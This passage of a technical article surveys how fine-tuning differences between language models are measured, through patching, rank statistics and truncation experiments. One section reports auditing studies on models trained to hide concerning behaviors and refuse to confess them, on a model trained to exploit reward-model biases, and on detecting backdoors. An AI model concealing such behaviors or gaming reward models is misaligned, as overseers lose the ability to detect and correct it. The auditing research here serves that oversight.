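| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% |

If the two lists for the 8B model were picked at random, they would share about 2% of the heads and 0.2% of the neurons. The estimates are therefore good enough for a first search, but in the two larger models they miss about half of the top neurons. The overlap doesn't show whether the missed neurons had large effects or only just made the exact list.

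Sun and colleagues also copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models together. This recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following, more than copying the 5% that activation patching ranked highest. For Llama-3.1-8B, 5% is about 23,000 neurons, similar to the number of safety neurons that Chen and colleagues patched. When Sun's team copied only the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one instruction, compliance with that instruction usually improved the most.

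There is much less evidence on the third count, how many parameters someone must reset to remove a behavior. For writing in capital letters, Sun and colleagues found that removing certain early neurons made performance collapse, and that restoring those neurons in the base model recovered much of it. But removing a component can also destroy abilities that the base model already had, so measuring the third count requires resetting the component's weights to their base-model values.

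### Why weight counts and activation counts differ

Suppose a neuron multiplies one input by one weight. Training raises its weight from 2 to 3, and changes in an earlier layer raise its input from 1 to 4. Its activation goes from 2 × 1 = 2 to 3 × 4 = 12, an increase of 10.

| Copied into the base model | Resulting activation | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neuron's activation | 12 | 100% |
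| The neuron's own weight | 3 × 1 = 3 | 10% |
| The earlier layer's weights | 2 × 4 = 8 | 60% |
| Both sets of weights | 3 × 4 = 12 | 100% |

Activation patching attributes the whole gap to this neuron, while weight patching attributes only a tenth of the gap to it. The two separate weight patches add up to only 70% of the gap, because the larger weight has more effect when the input is also larger. A ranking based on single weight patches therefore underestimates this neuron's contribution.

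If training had left the neuron's weight at 2, copying the weight would do nothing, but copying the activation would still close the whole gap. The same may be true of the 17 heads that repaired the medical model.

Changing one neuron's weights can alter the activations of 50 later neurons whose own weights stay the same, so 51 neurons count as changed by activation but only one by weight. The weight count can also be larger: if training changes only the weights that 50 neurons apply to an input that is always zero on the test prompts, all 50 count as changed by weight and none by activation. That input might be nonzero on other prompts, so the activation count can grow as prompts are added, while the number of changed weights stays the same.

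## Measuring the rank of the difference

Rank counts the independent directions along which two models differ, so unlike the number of changed parameters, it doesn't depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its weights. The two counts can be very different. For example, the reinforcement-learning updates that left most parameters unchanged were still nearly full-rank. But rank can be defined in several ways, which can give values from 2 to 89 for the same pair of models.

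### Singular value decomposition

Subtracting a weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model gives the weight difference, ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction (v), multiplies that by the singular value (σ), and outputs the result along another direction (u). The v directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the u directions. The largest singular value comes first. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero.

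Suppose training adds 2 to both diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix and 1 to the other two. All four parameters change, and SVD splits the change into two pieces with singular values 3 and 1:

| Piece | Top row | Bottom row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| σ = 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The larger piece responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the smaller one to the difference between them. The squared singular values add up to 9 + 1 = 10, which is also the sum of the squared entries (4 + 1 + 1 + 4). Researchers call this total the energy, and the larger piece holds 90% of it. Truncation keeps only the k largest pieces, and no matrix of rank k is closer to the original in squared error than the truncated one.

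The same method works on activations. A researcher runs both models on the same prompts, subtracts the base model's activations at one layer from the fine-tuned model's, and stacks the results in a matrix with one row per prompt. The v directions are then the residual stream directions along which the two models differ most on those prompts. The rows have to be differences, unlike those in the four-component test on Llama-3.2-1B.

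### Four rank statistics

Exact rank is rarely useful for a trained model, because even a tiny singular value counts as a full direction. Four other statistics take the sizes into account:

- Stable rank: the sum of all σ², divided by the largest σ².
- Participation ratio: the square of the sum of σ², divided by the sum of σ⁴. This is the same formula as for component shares, with each direction's share of the energy in place of a component's share of the gap.
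- Effective rank: exp(−sum of p ln p), where p is each singular value divided by the sum of them all.
- 90% energy rank: the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.

Suppose a weight difference has one singular value of 10 and one hundred singular values of 1. Their squares sum to 100 + 100 = 200, so the stable rank is 200 / 100 = 2. The participation ratio is 200² / (10,000 + 100), or about 4. For the effective rank, the large value has a share of 10/110 and each small one has 1/110. The entropy of these shares is 4.49, so the effective rank is e^4.49, or about 89. Capturing 90% of the energy, which is 180, takes 81 singular values, because the large one contributes 100 and 80 small ones contribute the rest.

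| Statistic | One value of 10, one hundred of 1 | One value of 10, one hundred of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact rank | 101 | 101 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.02 |
| Effective rank | 89 | 20 |
| 90% energy rank | 81 | 1 |

Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy in the top direction, so a long tail of small singular values barely raises it. Effective rank is based on the entropy of the singular values without squaring them, which gives the tail much more influence. In the second column, the tail holds only 1% of the energy but raises the effective rank to 20. Computing the entropy from squared singular values would give 20 for the first column, so a published effective rank is hard to interpret without its formula.

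### Spectral rank and behavioral rank

These are all spectral ranks because they depend only on the singular values. The behavioral rank is the smallest k at which a truncated difference recovers a stated share of the behavioral gap. To find it, a researcher truncates every weight difference to rank k, adds the results to the base model, and scores the model at each k. Plotting the scores against k gives a recovery curve whose units are singular directions, ranked by singular value.

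Spectral and behavioral rank can differ because a singular value measures how much a matrix scales inputs along a particular direction, and actual inputs may have only a small component in that direction. Suppose an update has singular values of 10 and 1. If typical inputs have a component of 0.1 along the first v direction and 5 along the second, the two pieces move the output by 1 and 5. The first piece holds 99% of the energy, but the second moves the output five times as far. Later layers may also shrink one of these changes and amplify the other.

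David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) show in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* that closeness in weights can be a poor guide to closeness in behavior. They compressed math adapters for Mistral-7B to about one bit per number using two methods. The first minimized the error in the weights and had a slightly lower relative error than the second (0.54, against 0.56), but it kept only 3% of the improvement in held-out loss, while the second kept 86%. The first method saved space partly by deleting rows whose removal added little squared error but which were important for the behavior.

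### Truncating three ordinary fine-tunes

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, measured spectral and behavioral rank on the same models. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on counterfactual facts, medical exam questions and writing database queries in SQL, with one model per task. They then truncated the differences in 196 matrices and scored each truncated model. Recomputed as shares of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models, the results are:

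| | Facts | Medical | SQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable rank | 21 | 45 | 70 |
| Effective rank | 446 | 778 | 730 |
| Energy in the top 128 directions | 55% | 36% | 40% |
| Recovery at rank 8 | 71% | 49% | −139% |
| Recovery at rank 32 | 82% | 72% | 25% |
| Recovery at rank 128 | 92% | 86% | 85% |

On the medical task, 128 directions per matrix hold about a third of the energy but recover 86% of the gap, so the behavioral rank is much lower than one would estimate from the energy. Still, only the facts model recovers 90% of the gap by rank 128.

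At rank 8, with only the top eight directions, the SQL model scores 47.2%, well below both its base (63.2%) and the full fine-tune (74.8%). Stopping there would have suggested that the leading directions carry no SQL skill. At rank 32 the model is slightly better than its base, and the next 96 directions add most of the gain.

How much a task appears to lose also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the gain from fine-tuning. At rank 128, the facts model scores 4.9 percentage points below the full fine-tune, compared with 1.4 for the medical model and 1.7 for the SQL model. But fine-tuning had raised the facts score by 58 points and the others by only 10 to 12, so the facts model loses the smallest share of its gain.

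Tang and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same tasks. A rank-8 adapter scored 74.0% on SQL, which closes about 93% of the gap. So eight directions per matrix are enough for the skill when training is limited to eight from the start, even though cutting the finished fine-tune down to eight leaves it worse than the base model. A high behavioral rank describes the particular update and the order in which a researcher cuts its directions, so it doesn't show that the behavior needs that many.

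The curves come from only one fine-tune per task, and other runs might give different ones. When Tang and colleagues repeated the facts training with five seeds, the full scores ranged from 68.5% to 75.2%. They also point out that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can add a full-rank change unrelated to the task. This raises effective rank more than stable rank.

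### One direction per matrix after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the lowest behavioral ranks. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained this way with no rank limit and added only the top singular direction of each weight difference to the base model. They report that this recovered 99.17% of the reasoning capability on average. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed more directions.

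This is consistent with the finding that such updates are nearly full-rank, because exact rank also counts tiny singular values. The 99% is a share of the trained model's accuracy, although the abstract describes it as a share of the performance gains.

Cai and colleagues also rescaled each remaining piece to the size of the full update. If the top direction holds 4% of the energy, this makes it five times as strong as it was in the trained model. The experiment therefore shows that one direction per matrix is enough when strengthened, but not that the rest of the update does nothing. Some of the strengthening was unnecessary, since accuracy peaked at about 0.7 times the full size. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), which builds on the result, uses the same rescaling.

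The top direction wasn't the only useful one. When Cai and colleagues added other directions one at a time, those with smaller singular values gave lower accuracy, but several of the larger ones still contributed substantially. These directions may be partly interchangeable, like redundant attention heads. "Rank one" here means one direction in every matrix, so a model with 196 matrices has 196 directions.

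### Hidden behaviors in the top direction

A low behavioral rank could also help auditors find hidden behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it.

In *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, researchers kept only the top singular direction of each matrix in a model's update, added this truncated update to the base model, and asked the resulting model 15 general questions that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviors, and the attempt succeeded if another language model judged one of them correct. They repeated the experiment nine times. Attempts succeeded for 85–98% of the models that had learned their behavior from synthetic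 documents describing it, but only 18–38% of those trained on example conversations.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a conference abstract on the same method, concludes that fine-tuning concentrates behavioral changes geometrically. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it mostly measured whether a model would talk about its behavior. Before being trained not to confess, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. According to Anthropic's post on the benchmark, the strongest version of that training cut confessions to under 2% for both kinds of model. Truncation may have undone this training, which would restore many more confessions in models that used to confess readily.

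The researchers suggest that the top direction holds the behavior and the weaker ones hold the concealment, but they haven't verified this. Weakening the whole update might also remove the concealment before the behavior. Scaling down the full adapter until it matched the truncated one in size would test that, but the write-up doesn't include this control.

The low rank was also partly due to LoRA, which all 56 models used and which caps the rank before training starts. In the adapter the researchers plotted, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, compared with 21 to 70 for the full fine-tunes by Tang and colleagues. The cap may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks and models also differed. Still, a low rank in a LoRA adapter is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would also produce one.

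A brief follow-up used a LoRA model with many hidden behaviors, trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. Its stable ranks were much higher. With ten guesses based on the model's answers, GPT-5 identified none of the biases at rank 1 and three at each of ranks 2 and 3. This fits the idea that more behaviors need more directions, but the follow-up tested only one model.

*Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* uses the top singular directions for detection instead. It checks whether a model's activations line up with these directions, and reports near-perfect detection of backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Such a direction is useful for monitoring even if the backdoor also needs many other directions to work.

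### Rank one and one bit

The controls missing from the auditing study are available for a different kind of fine-tune. David and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on math problems paired with the correct final answer but reasoning from another problem. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they kept only the top singular direction of each adapter matrix and stored each number in one bit, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before the bad training.

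This might suggest that the top direction held something useful and the other 15 held the damage. The control runs, averaged over three seeds, rule that out. The last column treats the drop from the base model to the damaged one as the gap:

| Version of the adapter | Accuracy | Share of the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 77.6% | 0% |
| Full adapter, 16 bits | 23.8% | 100% |
| Full adapter, 1 bit | 65.1% | 23% |
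| Top direction, 16 bits | 42.8% | 65% |
| Top direction, 1 bit | 83.2% | −11% |
| Other 15 directions, 16 bits | 30.9% | 87% |
| Random rank-1 projection, 16 bits | 80.1% | −5% |
| Full adapter, scaled to the size of the top direction | 23.9% | 100% |

The top direction alone does about two thirds of the damage when stored at 16 bits but none when stored at one bit, although the rank is the same. This is probably mainly because one-bit storage also makes the update smaller. David and colleagues got most of the recovery by keeping the top direction at full precision and multiplying it by a suitable constant below 1. One-bit storage still did slightly better than shrinking alone at the same size, so shrinkage doesn't explain the whole effect.

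Scaling the full adapter to the size of its top direction had no effect. If the top direction accounts for most of the adapter's size, this control barely shrank the adapter, so it provides little evidence about stronger shrinkage. The random projection is more informative. It discards nearly all of the update and ends up slightly above the base model, so a researcher can "repair" this model without finding any special direction.

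The damage isn't additive either. The top direction alone causes 65% of the full damage and the other 15 together cause 87% without it, a total of 152%. Removing the top direction at full strength would therefore reduce the damage by only 13%.

David and colleagues also tested every run of consecutive directions, such as 3 to 7. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the leading directions were strongly harmful, a middle range helped, and the last ones had little effect. For these adapters, the order of the singular values is a poor guide to how useful each direction is.

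They then trained adapters with different rank limits and compressed them all to rank 1 and one bit. Those trained at rank 1 reached about 60%, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached about 78–81%. As with SQL, two updates with the same final rank behaved differently because one was trained with a higher rank limit.

### What the tail contains

When a truncated model keeps its new skill, the discarded tail may hold nothing important, or it may hold other behaviors. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, argue that it holds shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the correct label in the training data but aren't the reason it is correct. In the CivilComments dataset, for example, comments that mention certain groups of people are often toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

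They fine-tuned all the weights of three models on four such datasets, truncated the updates, and compared accuracy on examples where the shortcut works with accuracy on examples where it fails. In all 12 combinations, truncation narrowed the gap between the two by 23–68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The abstract gives the reduction as up to fivefold, but 68% is about threefold. The choice of directions mattered as well as their number, since keeping the smallest singular values instead of the largest made accuracy collapse faster than the shortcut, and keeping random directions gave results in between.

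The task and the shortcut therefore have different behavioral ranks within the same update, though a matrix has only one stable rank. This difference wasn't visible in the singular values, which looked alike on every dataset and had no clear break. Truncation also moves a model back toward its base, which never learned the shortcut from this data. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement, but they didn't measure how much.

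Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, treat the tail as noise from training. Their method estimates the noise level from the median singular value and, for a square matrix, drops all singular values below about 2.86 times that median. In the example with one value of 10 and one hundred of 1, it would keep only the direction with value 10. Across 14 full fine-tunes, the truncated models kept 97.3% of the fine-tuned score on the new task and regained about 81% of the performance that fine-tuning had lost on nine unrelated benchmarks.

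They also tried shrinking the difference by blending the fine-tuned weights with the base weights. Blending kept 97.5% of the score on the new task and regained 76% of the losses, which is within the margin of error of truncation's result. The clearest difference between the two methods was on benchmarks that fine-tuning had happened to improve, where truncation kept 73% of the gains and blending kept 56%. Truncation seems to remove something more specific than shrinkage does, but blending provides most of the same benefit without SVD.

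These results look less contradictory when compared by number of directions. Sun and Troitskii kept 5–20% of the singular values, and in a matrix 3,584 wide, as in their largest model, 10% is 359 directions. In the SQL fine-tune, directions 33 to 128 supplied 60% of the gain. Truncating at rank 32 discards those directions as part of the tail, but Sun and Troitskii would have kept most of them.

### One matrix at a time or the whole network

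The strongest evidence for a high behavioral rank comes from small networks. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers with 0.3 to 2.2 million parameters to add, multiply and sum squares modulo 97. Truncating each weight difference to rank 50 kept about 88% of the energy but left accuracy at chance, around 1%. Accuracy began to recover at rank 80 to 100.

Xu compared a network with random initial weights to the same network after training, keeping the embeddings and output layers at their trained values and truncating the differences in everything else. This is quite different from comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, because the untrained network has no abilities that need preserving.

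Weight decay may account for much of the result. At Xu's settings, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to less than 0.2% of their size by the time the networks had learned the tasks (in the runs with published step counts). The difference then contains a negative copy of the random starting weights, so truncating it leaves part of that randomness in the network. A large square matrix of random numbers needs about 51% of its directions to hold 90% of its energy, and Xu's differences needed a similar share, 44–52%. Truncating the trained weights would be a better test of whether the learned solution is full-rank.

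The results also varied a lot between runs. At rank 64, average accuracy ranged from 3% to 87% and was lowest with the strongest weight decay. Xu's introduction gives about 1% for rank 64, far below most of the results in the table.

To measure rank across the whole network, Xu then saved the network at many points in training, listed all its parameters in one long vector each time, and found the main directions of the path those vectors traced. Five directions were enough to recover 93–99% of the final accuracy. Xu concludes that the solution is low-rank globally and full-rank locally.

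But if all of a network's parameters are treated as one vector, the difference between any two networks is a single direction, and adding that difference to the starting network gives the trained network exactly. The count of three to five therefore describes how much the path of training curved, not how many separate changes the final network needs. Each such direction can alter every parameter in every matrix, so five of them aren't comparable to five singular directions in one matrix.

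### Directions in the activations

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* measures behavioral rank in activations. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to answer questions such as "What month is four months after June?", in one case by training on the right answers and in the other by training only the model's internal representation of the numbers. The SVD covered the differences at layer 18, at the last token of each of 1,074 questions. Copying 16 directions gave the base model 91–94% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Recomputed as shares of the gap, the results are:

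| Directions copied | Trained on answers | Trained on representations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | 59% | 47% |
| 8 | 70% | 64% |
| 16 | 82% | 88% |
| 32 | 90% | 96% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% |

The behavioral rank at 90% is between 17 and 32 for both models if recovery keeps rising between the tested sizes. Copying 64 random directions closed only 2–3% of the gap, so the choice of directions matters.

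The rank of a weight change can't be used in place of the rank of the resulting change in activations. The adapter trained on representations had changed only one MLP, in layer 4, by one direction in each of its three weight matrices. Fourteen layers later, reproducing the effect on the activations took at least 17 directions. The MLP's neurons and the layers that follow are nonlinear, so a rank-1 change in weights can shift the activations in different directions for different prompts.

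The activation rank also depends on the prompts. A matrix with 20 rows can't have a rank above 20, no matter how the models differ, and prompts from one narrow template will usually give a lower rank than varied ones. This study used prompts that all had the same form, and it used the same prompts for finding the directions and for scoring, so the curve might rise more slowly on new questions.

Centering, or subtracting the average difference from every row, can change the measured rank even more. Many SVD-based analyses center by default. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 10 along one direction on every prompt, and by random amounts of typical size 1 along each of a hundred others. Without centering, the singular values have the same proportions as in the first rank example, so the stable rank is 2. Centering removes the constant shift and leaves the hundred small directions,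 which raises the stable rank to 100.

That constant shift may be what an auditor wants to find. *Diff Mining* describes a method by Minder and colleagues, the Activation Difference Lens, that averages the activation differences over a reference text and uses the average to find words related to the fine-tuning. Adding the average back into the model steers it toward text that reveals what it learned. Centering makes sense for measuring how the change varies between prompts, but it removes any part of the change that is the same on all of them. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* did not center its differences.

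SVD ranks directions by how much the activations differ along them, which may not match their effect on behavior. In the same study, the number of months to add accounted for 64% of the variance in the differences for the representation-trained model, while the sum (the starting month's number plus the months to add) accounted for 44%. These shares can total more than 100% because the two quantities overlap. Replacing the 16 copied values with their average over all questions with the same sum raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% (unpatched) to 60.5%. Using averages over questions that added the same number of months lowered it to 22.2%. The number of months explained more of the variance but was less useful to copy, so ranking directions by their measured effect might reach 90% with fewer directions.

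## How the choice of intervention changes the result

Every count so far, whether of heads, parameters or directions, depends on the intervention used. A researcher chooses which model to modify, which prompts to run and which values to copy. Changing any of these choices can turn a small count into a large one for the same two models.

### Installing a behavior and removing it

Installing a behavior in the base model tests whether the copied parts are sufficient, and removing it from the changed model tests whether they are necessary. In the earlier example with two relevant changes, A and B, the counts for installing and removing differed by one.

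The two counts can differ much more when more parts are involved. Suppose a behavior appears whenever at least 3 of 10 equivalent heads have their fine-tuned values. Installing it takes 3 heads, but removing it takes 8, because resetting 7 still leaves 3 in place. Someone who knew only the first count might wrongly expect resetting 3 heads to remove the behavior.

The direction also determines which parts a one-at-a-time search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this for patching within one model. When the behavior needs both of two parts, installing one at a time finds neither, while removing one at a time finds both. When either part is enough, installing finds both and removing finds neither. A ranking from one direction can therefore leave out parts that matter in the other.

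In Loos and Eberle's cache experiments, the result depended on whether the transplant included the last prompt token. Transplanting the misaligned model's stored attention data for every prompt token except the last did not make base versions of two Qwen models misaligned. Yet the misaligned models mostly lost the behavior when they had to use the base model's data for the same tokens, so at this setting the data was necessary but not sufficient. When the transplant also included the last token, much of the misalignment carried over to the base model.

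### Self-repair

A removal test can also understate a component's importance because later components make up for its loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each layer's attention output, one layer at a time, with that layer's attention output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the top answer's logit, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logits, so removing a layer that contributed 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only 0.3.

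The effect varies a lot between prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced individual heads in several models on ordinary text. For the same head, later components sometimes made up for almost none of the loss and sometimes for more than all of it. Part of this compensation comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so normalization scales up everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

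Self-repair can hide the contribution of a whole group of components. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much to this prediction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

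To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They then rank the heads by how much the effect increases. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The same procedure would suit a comparison of two models, with the chosen heads reset to their base values before looking for heads whose effect has grown.

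It is disputed whether the backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the components that seem to repair the damage were opposing the main signal all along, in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, and this looks like a repair. They tested four instruction-tuned models that had to judge whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons, and measured how much other components contributed:

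contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

Ahmad and colleagues selected 81 later neurons and directions because they write words for truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies used different tasks and measures. Because of how the 81 were selected, the proportion that opposes the signal may not hold for other components.

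All four studies modify one model at a time, so they don't show how strongly a fine-tuned model would compensate if a researcher reset some of its parts to base values. Such a reset usually disturbs the model less than inserting activations from an unrelated prompt, but if compensation is proportional to the disturbance, later components would offset the same share of it. They could also offset a signal that a researcher installs, because their opposition would rise and fall with the signal's strength. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in the base versions of their models. Self-repair could therefore make a local difference look more diffuse whether a researcher removes the signal or installs it.

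### Crossing early and late layers

The effect of a patch also depends on the rest of the network. Zhou measured this by splitting a base model and a descendant (a model made by training the base model further) at the same layer, about 60% of the way through in most tests, and running all four combinations of early and late layers.

Each combination needs a score. Both models continue the same prompt, always choosing their most probable token, until they disagree. The score at that position, Y, is the logit of the descendant's token minus the logit of the base model's token. With early layers written first, the late layers have two effects:

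effect after base state = Y(base, descendant) − Y(base, base)

effect after descendant state = Y(descendant, descendant) − Y(descendant, base)

interaction = effect after descendant state − effect after base state

Here are some invented scores:

| | Base late layers | Descendant late layers | Effect of late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base early layers | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Descendant early layers | −1 | +3 | +4 |

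The interaction is 3 logits and the whole gap is 6. Installing the late layers in the base model closes 17% of the gap, but removing them from the descendant eliminates 67% of it. The share of the difference attributed to the late layers therefore depends on the direction of the test.

The early layers show the same discrepancy, with a share of 33% when installed and 83% when removed. The two installation shares add up to 50% and the two removal shares to 150%, because installing only one half leaves out the interaction, while removing either half eliminates it. The interaction is the same whichever half the researcher swaps, so a positive value means only that the halves work better together. It is positive if the behavior needs changes in both halves and negative if a change in either half is enough.

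OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on math, had almost no interaction between its early and late layers on math prompts. Its late layers raised the score by 3.43 logits when they received input from the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they received it from OpenMath2's own. So a large learned effect in the late layers can be almost the same size when their input comes from a model without the math training.

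Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned model's late layers added an average of 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.44 when they followed their own. The difference, 1.68 logits, is the interaction between early and late layers. The instruction-tuned model's token became the top guess in 22% of cases with the base model's early layers and 51% with the instruction-tuned model's. Installing the late layers in the base model would therefore show less than a third of the logit effect found by removing them from the instruction-tuned model.

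Across seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B tested on the same 1,400 prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 logits (OpenMath2) to +2.20 logits (the last stage of Tulu, an openly documented instruction-tuned model). Zhou scored each model at the tokens where it first departed from the base model, so the seven results come from different tokens. Models with larger logits will also tend to have larger interactions. Reporting each interaction as a share of that model's gap would help.

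### The same answers, learned from different cues

Zhou then changed only how the prompt asked for the behavior, keeping the problems, target answers and training settings the same. He trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or the answer spelled backward. The familiar version of the prompt named the format in ordinary language, and the other version used a made-up code such as "::DAX::".

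Both versions followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but the interactions differed, in logits:

| Model and training run | Familiar instruction | Made-up code | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
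| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The made-up code raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already recognize a familiar instruction, so the new late layers can use their output, whereas the early layers must first learn what a made-up code stands for.

The size of the shift is much less certain than its sign. Qwen's shift varied threefold between runs that differed only in the random seed. When the score leaves out the wrong token and uses only the target token's logit, Qwen's average shift falls to 2.15, and its 95% interval (0.06 to 5.05) almost reaches zero. Llama's shift barely changes.

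Five of the six Llama interactions are negative, so those late layers had a larger effect when given the base model's state than when given their own model's state. One possible reason is that the trained early layers already produce part of the same effect. Whatever the reason, two models that behave almost identically can differ in whether their late layers are enough to produce that behavior.

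### Which prompts

The interaction also depends on the prompts. Zhou continued Llama-3.1-8B's pre-training on biomedical text, which made it about 4.8% better at predicting such text. The interaction was +0.018 on the common prompts (a mixture of general questions, conversations, formatting instructions and safety tests) and +0.283 on biomedical prompts. Someone who tested only the common prompts would have concluded that there was no interaction. Even the biomedical result is small next to the +1.57 of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama on the common prompts.

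Choosing prompts includes choosing which tokens to score. When Zhou scored random later tokens where the models disagreed, instead of the first one, the interaction in the five pairs fell to 56% of its original size.

For a count of components, the prompts can matter even more. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model ten skills, each of which depends equally on its own five heads:

| Prompts | Share of the gap per head | k90 |
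| --- | --- | --- |
| One skill | 20% for five heads | 5 |
| All ten skills equally | 2% for fifty heads | 45 |

Suppose fine-tuning changes ten skills, each in a separate set of five attention heads. A researcher who tests one skill will find five changed heads and call the change local, while one who mixes prompts for all ten will find fifty and call it diffuse. Both counts are correct for their prompts. To tell ten local changes from one diffuse change, the researcher can rank the heads separately for each kind of prompt and compare the highest-ranked heads. Ten local changes give lists with no heads in common, while one diffuse change gives roughly the same fifty heads each time.

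The location can differ between kinds of prompts too. In *Represented but misread*, the drop in accuracy at judging authorship came from the early layers. Further training also made several models better at judging whether negated statements were true, an improvement that came from weights in the middle layers. Recovery can vary with the prompts as well, as it did between test sets for the safety neurons.

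Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow sets of prompts for exploring and wide ones for confirming a result. That also seems right when comparing two models, as long as the final claim covers only the kinds of prompts in the wide set.

### Which values to copy

"Patching a neuron" can mean several different things. Suppose a neuron's activation on some prompt is 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. A researcher could put any of these values into the base model:

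| Value copied | New activation | Share of the distance from 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned activation on the same prompt | 3 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned average over all prompts | 2 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned activation on another prompt | 5 | 200% |
| Zero | 0 | −50% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the same problem within one model. They treat each replacement of a neuron's activation as a dose of the contrast between a true and a false statement, and they find that the dose varies across prompts when the replacement is zero or an average. A weak effect may therefore mean either that the neuron hardly matters or that the dose was small.

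Copying the activation from the same prompt is usually best when comparing two models, because it transfers exactly what training changed on that prompt. Using an average activation instead, as Yang and colleagues did for the toxic neurons, can work for a constant push toward or away from certain words, but it would erase information that has to differ between prompts, such as which name comes next.

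The researcher can let later components respond to the patch, which measures its total effect, or freeze them at their original values, which measures its direct effect on the output. If later layers compensate for 70% of a layer's removal, removing a layer that contributes 1 logit lowers the logit by 0.3, or by 1 if everything else is frozen. Freezing makes effects easier to add up, but it leaves out everything a component does through later ones. In McGrath and colleagues' model, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, so a count based on direct effects would make the behavior look concentrated near the output.

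### Whose text the model reads

When a model writes a long answer, it reads its own earlier words, which can keep the behavior going without any patch. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to answer in German. If both models read the start of a German answer written by the fine-tuned model, the base model will probably continue in German too. Most of the gap then lies in the first few tokens, and a score averaged over the whole answer measures little beyond them. If each hybrid writes its own answer, one early English word can lead to an English answer, so a small failure at the start can look like a complete one.

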